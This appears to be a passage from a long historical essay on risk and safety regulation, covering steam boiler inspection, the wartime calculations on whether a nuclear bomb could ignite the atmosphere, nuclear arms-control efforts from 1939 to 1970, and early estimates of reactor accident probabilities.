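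Manufacturers argued more convincingly that they knew more about boilers than scientists or officials did. Even members of the Royal Society admitted to Parliament that they lacked practical experience. Fixed rules could also become obsolete. In 1865 France abolished its thickness formula, partly because manufacturers saw no point in buying better metal if they could not make the walls thinner. But the rules had not stopped innovation. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside narrow tubes, which avoided the thick walls that the formula required for wide boilers. In the 1890s the Royal Navy bought his design for its cruisers.

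The cost of the safety rules is harder to judge. In 1860 French boiler-makers complained that their British rivals made boilers for 30% to 40% less, but they blamed more expensive coal and metal and smaller workshops, not the rules.

British critics objected to almost every extension of government safety inspection on the grounds that it would make owners careless, because they would assume the inspector had taken over responsibility. Some enginemen disliked locked valves because these took control away from the person operating the boiler. One steamboat mechanic described carrying out orders from his captain that he knew were dangerous, and wanted the right to refuse.

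### Inspection by users and insurers

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers formally established an association to inspect members' boilers. Fairbairn advocated high-pressure steam and said openly that he wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association charged thirty shillings a year for each boiler, plus a membership fee. It refused to offer insurance, arguing that insured owners would take less care.

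Many owners wanted insurance anyway. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found an insurance company, and by 1865 it insured more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000. The company charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and 3 for insurance, with premiums depending mainly on the boiler's age. Its inspectors visited five times a year to look for corrosion and recommend repairs. In the 1860s about 2 in every 10,000 boilers under insurers' inspection exploded each year, a third of the national rate.

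Part of this difference probably arose because careful owners were more likely to insure. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy, but they could not shut down a dangerous boiler, and some owners would not stop production long enough for a proper internal inspection. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than one boiler in five.

By the 1880s they covered about half. This growth should not have changed the national rate if inspection had merely attracted careful owners. If inspection prevented explosions, and the gap between inspected and uninspected boilers stayed the same, the rate should have fallen from 6 to about 4.5. It was 4.9 between 1882 and 1892. But France's rate also fell, to 4.8, although users' associations there covered only about 30% of boilers even at the start of the 20th century. Better materials, such as the mild steel that replaced wrought iron, may therefore explain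 much of the decline in both countries.

The British government left most boiler inspection to the insurers. A select committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, but its chairman had a conflict of interest because he sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed official inquiries, but it did not provide for inspection or for the licences that trade unions wanted for boiler attendants. According to Fressoz, Britain had no safety regulations for industrial boilers until 1902.

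American factories and sawmills were much more dangerous. The steamboat Acts did not cover their boilers, and the Hartford company, which began insuring boilers in the 1860s, had too few customers to have the same effect as the British insurers. Between 1882 and 1892, about 20 in every 10,000 American boilers exploded each year, four times the British rate.

In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published rules for building stationary boilers, which became binding where states and cities adopted them. The code has since addressed faults that can go unnoticed through years of safe use. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, warns that boilers with overlapping seams can develop cracks very slowly, and that firing them only a few times a year makes the problem worse. The code bars such boilers from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old.

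## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere? Calculations before nuclear tests

In 1942, physicists in the United States considered whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The Franklin Institute had settled some arguments about boilers by bursting a few in a quarry, but the physicists could not settle this question by testing a bomb, because the test might end life on Earth.

About eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs, which get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller asked whether a bomb's heat might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the air around it. If that fusion heated the next layer of air enough to fuse as well, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes the same worry about the hydrogen in seawater.

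J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile another physicist, Hans Bethe, calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton never saw the calculation and, according to Bethe, kept worrying.

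### Heat gained and heat lost

Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse, but both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless the air is so hot that they collide extremely fast. At lower temperatures a few pairs still fuse through a quantum effect called tunnelling, but their number falls steeply as the air cools.

The fragments of each reaction hit other particles and heat the air. Some of this heat goes to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays mostly pass through the surrounding air and carry energy out of the hot region.

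Suppose fusion adds one unit of heat to a patch of air every microsecond, and radiation removes two. The patch cools, fusion slows down, and the reaction dies out. But at a higher temperature, fusion might add heat faster than radiation removes it, so the air is safe from any bomb, however hot, only if the losses exceed the gains at every temperature.

Many scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why the Sun keeps burning if air and water cannot. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that radiation escapes from the Sun's interior very slowly, so the interior stays hot. A bomb heats only a small volume, which loses its energy to the surroundings almost at once.

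### The 1946 report

The fullest surviving calculation is LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the most pessimistic version, they assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, at any speed, as if they did not repel each other. Each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, about the maximum possible, and all the energy stayed where it was produced.

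Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how the three men expressed the result as a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The reaction can sustain itself only if the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is below 1. This ratio fell as the air got hotter, to about 2 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but it stayed above 1 at every temperature. Reaching such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, escaping X-rays would also take energy from hot electrons, and this extra loss was expected to stop the reaction. Bethe estimated that the air around an existing bomb reached about a million degrees, some 100,000 times lower.

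Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide because of the shock and radioactive contamination it caused. They also thought that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. They concluded that it would be unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

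### What physicists knew before the first test

LA-602 came a year after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, so it cannot show how good the argument was when Los Alamos took the risk. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but no copy seems to be publicly available. Bethe remembered Konopinski's work as much better than his own and said that it had settled the question before the test. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates by then, so the physicists had to rely on theory.

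In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was then arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make Trinity look riskier.

Fermi had jokingly taken bets before the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said his only worry that morning was that the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

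The question came up again in 1946, when the US Navy was planning tests that included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He seems to have feared the explosion less than a public reaction against science if the safety argument turned out to be flimsy.

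In an article that March, Bethe used the stars to check the calculations. Even at the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, hydrogen takes millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. He also pointed out that the nuclei around a bomb would move more slowly than those in laboratory experiments, so the calculation didn't depend on unexplored high energies. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their temperatures also came from theory. He wrote that a new and detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

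Later work showed that the wartime physicists had been right by a very large margin. In the 1950s, physicists made the missing measurements with an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and found that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than was assumed in LA-602. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to make the oceans explode. Seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

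### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton accepted a chance of about three in a million that the test would destroy the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Horgan's summary, Compton told her that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He also told her that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million.

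Retellings differ on the figure. PJ Media's *Robert Oppenheimer and the Time He Thought That Detonating the A-Bomb* (2025), an article on an opinion site, gives three in a million, which is nine times as high as one in three million. It also presents the number as a limit Compton set in advance, not the result of a calculation.

The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. Horgan became more cautious, writing in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* only that Compton "allegedly" gave Buck the figure.

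Bethe was not a neutral witness, since he was defending his own work. He had also sounded less certain after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1991 he also misremembered the date of Compton's interview, placing it in the late 1940s.

Even so, there is good reason to doubt that anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 compares the rates at which the air would gain and lose energy, and it gives no probability. The air could ignite only if the gains exceeded the losses. To get three in a million from this comparison, someone would have had to guess how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Compton may have made such a guess, or Buck may have misunderstood a remark about something else.

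If the figure of three in a million were genuine, the expected toll would have been about 7,000 deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting any future generations. A chance of one in three million would have meant fewer than 800 expected deaths.

### The Castle Bravo error

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the outcry contributed to the 1963 test ban, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* notes.

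The usual explanation for the unexpectedly large yield of the Castle Bravo test is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. In this account, the designers ignored the more common form, lithium-7, although fast neutrons can make it produce tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about estimates of very small risks, cites Bravo as a case where physicists understood the theory but left part of the process out of their model.

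This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test gave a value for one of its tritium-producing reactions that was more than six times lower than the Los Alamos estimate of that July. But when Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern codes, they found that lithium-7 had not contributed very much to the yield. They work at Los Alamos, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

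Outsiders probably cannot repeat these calculations, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story retold from memory. On either account, the yield was about 2.5 times what experienced physicists had predicted and nearly twice the highest value they had thought likely.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and his colleagues ask how far an error like this should change our confidence in a reassuring calculation. A safety report, they argue, gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is

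P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second the case where it is flawed. Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

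A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The flaw can be in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that left out radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

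The correction matters mainly when the stated probability is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Almost any realistic chance that the argument behind that figure is wrong would be larger than the figure itself.

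One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that a probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that because there is no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out.

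The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails, because there is usually no evidence to base it on. For the collider, Ord and colleagues show that if one in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, even a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require this chance to be below 0.15%. They say that nobody had justified so low a number. However, there was no justification for a higher number either, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, an American collider ran for five years on a safety report that didn't account for the fact that only people on surviving planets can look back at a record of safety. When two researchers corrected the mistake in 2005, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the earlier one.

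If we apply the formula to the atmosphere and take LA-602 to mean that ignition was impossible, the first term is zero. The second comes to three in a million if, for example, we assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument was unsound and a three-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if it was. Bravo gives some reason to take the first of these numbers seriously. We can infer less from it about the second, because a yield prediction has to be accurate, whereas the ignition argument held as long as the losses exceeded the gains. At a million degrees, the margin was so wide that an error of 2.5 times would have made no difference.

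An overlooked process could have been a bigger problem. Independent arguments help guard against this, since one may hold even if another fails. Bethe's comparison with stars did not depend on the details of LA-602. Physicists also learned during the war that a fission bomb could not easily ignite even liquid deuterium, which fuses far more readily than nitrogen. However, they had fewer independent people to check the work. Teller, who first raised the alarm, also co-wrote the report that dismissed it, which remained secret until 1979.

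## Attempts to restrain nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1970

The secrecy around the report on igniting the atmosphere developed from physicists' decision in 1939 to censor themselves. Over the next thirty years, scientists and governments also tried to limit nuclear weapons by arguing against using the bomb, proposing international ownership of the nuclear industry, opposing the hydrogen bomb and campaigning against tests.

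### Secrecy among physicists

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He imagined a nucleus that would release two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it. If each of those hit another such nucleus, the number of reactions would double at every step, and about 80 doublings would use up a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard knew of no nucleus that behaved like this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard was probably trying to interest the military, and that people in 1934 had some reason to take him for a crank.

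The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that uranium might be the material he had been looking for. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released, on average, more than one neutron. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he asked other physicists not to publish anything about chain reactions.

According to Wellerstein, American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not. In April 1939 his team published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted value is now 2.5). A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

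One refusal was enough to defeat the plan. If ten laboratories had each been 90% likely to keep quiet, independently of the others, the chance of all ten doing so would have been 35%. The idea was also easy to rediscover. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after the news of fission, Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

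Secrecy worked better for narrower results. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. German physicists had tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, so Fermi's finding might have helped them. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard. Grace concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. They may have made little difference in the end, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

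Szilard wanted some work on a bomb to continue, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American research. Grace and Wellerstein doubt that this letter sped up the American project much. A 1941 British report concluding that a bomb was feasible mattered more, but the chairman of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Meanwhile, John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, sent Moscow a summary. Ord thinks the Soviets may have seen the British findings slightly before the American scientists did.

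Soviet physicists also guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Spies later supplied Soviet scientists with about 10,000 typewritten pages, including detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. By common estimates, which Ord admits nobody can verify, this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. He argues that governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might fail, so one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work, which the bombing of Hiroshima revealed.

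### Advice against using the bomb on Japan

In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report warned that other countries already knew the basic science and would have bombs within a few years. It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a country that had used such a weapon without warning would struggle to win others' trust. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of other countries. If agreement was impossible, the committee argued, the United States would do better to delay any use and keep its lead for longer.

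A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton reluctantly concluded that no demonstration of the bomb was likely to end the war. Few bombs were available at first, and a failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to fight on. Supporters of an attack also expected an invasion of Japan to kill more people than the bombs would. Teller argued that using the bomb in war might increase the chance of peace by showing people how terrible it was.

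On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them. It never reached him. According to Ord, the petition mainly encouraged General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to act against Szilard and fire many signatories. By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and 140,000 within five months.

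The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima, which seems to support the Franck Report. But a public demonstration would also have proved that the bomb worked. To slow the arms race, it would have had to make the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, less suspicious, and he already knew from his spies that his allies had hidden the project from him.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried to deal with that problem in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt but that Churchill then rejected the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Bohr only thought he had convinced the president. The evidence favours their account, because in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected openness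 and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

### International ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. The State Department asked Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, for an American proposal. Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of it. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI that draw on nuclear history.

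The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. A country could build a reactor or a uranium plant legally, run it honestly for years, and then divert the material to bombs. Inspectors would have to work out what the country intended, and rival governments would have a strong motive to hide their intentions.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all activities considered dangerous: mining and refining uranium and thorium, making plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and building weapons. National governments could still do research and run power stations on fuel from the authority, under its licence and inspection.

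This would make violations easier to recognise. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside the authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so its staff would know what to look for. It would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own with which to respond.

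The plan had a technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would be hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort. Groves and some scientists attacked the idea at once, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that later experience has not supported it.

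Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and made large changes to it. On 14 June he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan.

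| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private firms run them under international oversight | No international ownership |
| Early steps | The authority starts work, then the US hands over its plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Response to violations | Other countries get a warning and can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

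Each side's official proposal required the other to take most of the early risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was, then abandon the plan and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both first. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs before they had any reliable way to find Soviet ones.

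Baruch insisted most strongly that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Wallace and others pointed out that removing the veto would make little practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and a veto in the Security Council could not prevent other countries from fighting. Baruch had made the veto a matter of principle, which left him little room to compromise.

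The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan because it could not work without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The Americans needed enough access to be sure the Soviets had no secret bomb project, but Stalin regarded that much access as a threat to his state. He had already committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American support was also weak. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and in 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Those officials also thought the bomb was needed to defend Europe.

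The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Conant and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had advised in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Their estimate was almost exactly right, which supported their case for sharing science, but an early Soviet bomb also gave the Americans more reason to fear cheating.

Zaidi and Dafoe can't test their conclusion against a second case, and they rely mostly on American records because historians have written less about the Soviet side. They suggest that control might have been possible if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in military power. Ord is more sympathetic to Bohr's earlier proposal. He argues that sharing the secret in 1944 would have done little harm because the Soviets were already stealing it, though he doubts anyone can say whether doing so would have prevented the Cold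 War.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

After the Soviet test, American officials considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", which would get much of its power from fusion. A fission bomb becomes hard to make safely beyond a certain size, because enough uranium or plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction by itself. Fusion fuel does not have this problem, so designers can keep adding more. A memorandum from the Atomic Energy Commission, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, describes a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

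The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. On 30 October 1949 all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report the General Advisory Committee (1949) questioned whether the country was producing enough material for fission bombs. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

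The General Advisory Committee objected mainly to the size of the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer (1949) wrote in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* that once physicists had solved the problem of starting the reaction, there would be "no limit to the explosive power" except what the military could deliver. Few military targets would need such a large weapon, so it would probably be used against cities.

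The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb a thousand times as powerful would destroy about a hundred times the area, whereas a thousand of the smaller bombs, spread out, could destroy a thousand times as much. This supported the committee's view that a large stock of fission bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet attack.

The members disagreed about what the United States should do if other countries developed the Super. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority statement, which said that the country should never build it and that the dangers to humanity "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that if the Soviets built one, American fission bombs would be an adequate reply. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a minority statement that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the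 president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and argued that other countries could probably detect a test from far away, even without inspectors. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* mistakenly attributes the proposal for a mutual ban to Oppenheimer and the unconditional refusal to Fermi.

Teller, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb. Teller argued that physicists could find out whether it was possible only by working on it, and that the Soviets might build one first. Lawrence lobbied in Washington and offered to help build the reactors that would make its fuel. Strauss wrote to Truman that the United States should be as well armed as any possible enemy, and that a government of atheists was unlikely to renounce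 the weapon on moral grounds. Most of the commissioners opposed a crash programme, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

Teller's existing design turned out not to work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

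Teller and Strauss were right that the Soviets would try to build a hydrogen bomb. A Soviet group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had started work on one in 1948, well before Truman's decision. In 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its power from fission, and in November 1955 they tested a true hydrogen bomb. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way.

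This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of setting an example, but weaker evidence against its claim that the United States could safely wait. In November 1952 the Americans also tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. Their hydrogen bomb had taken about 20 months from the new design to the first test. If they had started after the Soviet test in August 1953 and worked at the same speed, they would have had one by about April 1955, still ahead of the Soviets. But nobody in 1949 could have known this, and the estimate assumes that Teller and Ulam would have found their design without the earlier work.

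Fermi and Rabi's proposal required less trust in Stalin, because a test would have revealed a violation. The United States never made the offer, so historians can learn little from the Soviet archives about how he would have responded.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Campaigners had more success against nuclear tests, because the tests affected people in peacetime. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 made the danger of fallout well known. Large hydrogen bombs threw radioactive dust into the upper atmosphere, and it came down all over the world for years. The dust contained strontium-90, which children drank in milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. It collected in their bones and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium. Researchers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958, and found that the amount of strontium-90 in them had risen as testing increased.

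The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition to end nuclear tests, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. Teller opposed him, and compared the danger from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. They disagreed about whether very small doses of radiation did any harm, which nobody could measure directly. If the harm is proportional to the dose, Teller could correctly cite a tiny risk to each person, and Pauling a large number of deaths. For example, if fallout added one in 100,000 to each person's chance of dying of cancer, it would kill 30,000 of the three billion people alive in 1960.

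Opponents of a test ban also argued that it would prevent the development of better weapons and that the Soviets would cheat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon tested the largest bomb ever built.

Underground tests were the hardest part of the negotiations. Instruments abroad could detect an atmospheric test, as American instruments had in 1949, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to war, they gave up on a complete ban. The treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and needed no inspectors.

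The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined. France and China did not sign, and both tested above ground. The arms race continued, since all three signatories could still develop new weapons underground. The United States carried out most of its thousand or so tests after signing. The treaty worked well as a public health measure, but it would have done much more to restrain weapons if it had come before the hydrogen bomb or had included underground tests.

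### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty was possible

By 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. China became the fifth in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to stop this spread. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they could have access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested weapons counted as nuclear powers under the treaty, which required them only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

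The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither superpower had to disarm first or admit inspectors to its weapons plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checked records and materials at plants that other countries had declared, and did not have to own the world's uranium. This safeguard was weaker than the one Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, but much easier for governments to accept.

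By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, and neither wanted its allies or neighbours to have bombs of their own. The Soviets were especially worried about West Germany. Agreement became much easier once the Americans dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served.

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty's unequal terms for different reasons. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and gained from their neighbours' promise not to build one. Some, such as West Germany, relied on American protection and could not easily refuse. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and had no comparable guarantee, did not sign. Several signatories were unwilling to give up the option permanently, so the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.

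## How likely is a reactor accident? Estimates and experience

A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its fuel contains too little of the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The danger comes from the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel. A large amount can escape only if the fuel overheats and melts, in an accident called a core melt.

According to Goumri (2022), an American safety adviser admitted in 1955 that absolute safety was impossible and that the aim was an "acceptable calculated risk", although nobody at the time knew how to calculate that risk.

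### A worst case without a probability

The US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would not cover a very large accident. While preparing a law on liability, Congress asked how bad such an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission responded in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. The report assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007), stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. The report estimated that this would kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

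WASH-740 did not calculate how likely such an accident was. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission polled experts, who guessed around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. Operators had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody was liable for damage above $560 million, which was 8% of the damage in the worst case. Supporters of the cap said that companies would not build reactors without it. But the cap also meant that reactor owners, like the owners of steam boilers, would pay for only part of the harm they might cause.

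In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, which Wellock calls a major mistake. Reactors had grown, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to put this in context by estimating how likely such an accident was. One contractor could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, a limit that mostly reflected how little experience there was with reactors. Another estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The staff thought these figures were useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

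### Larger reactors and emergency cooling

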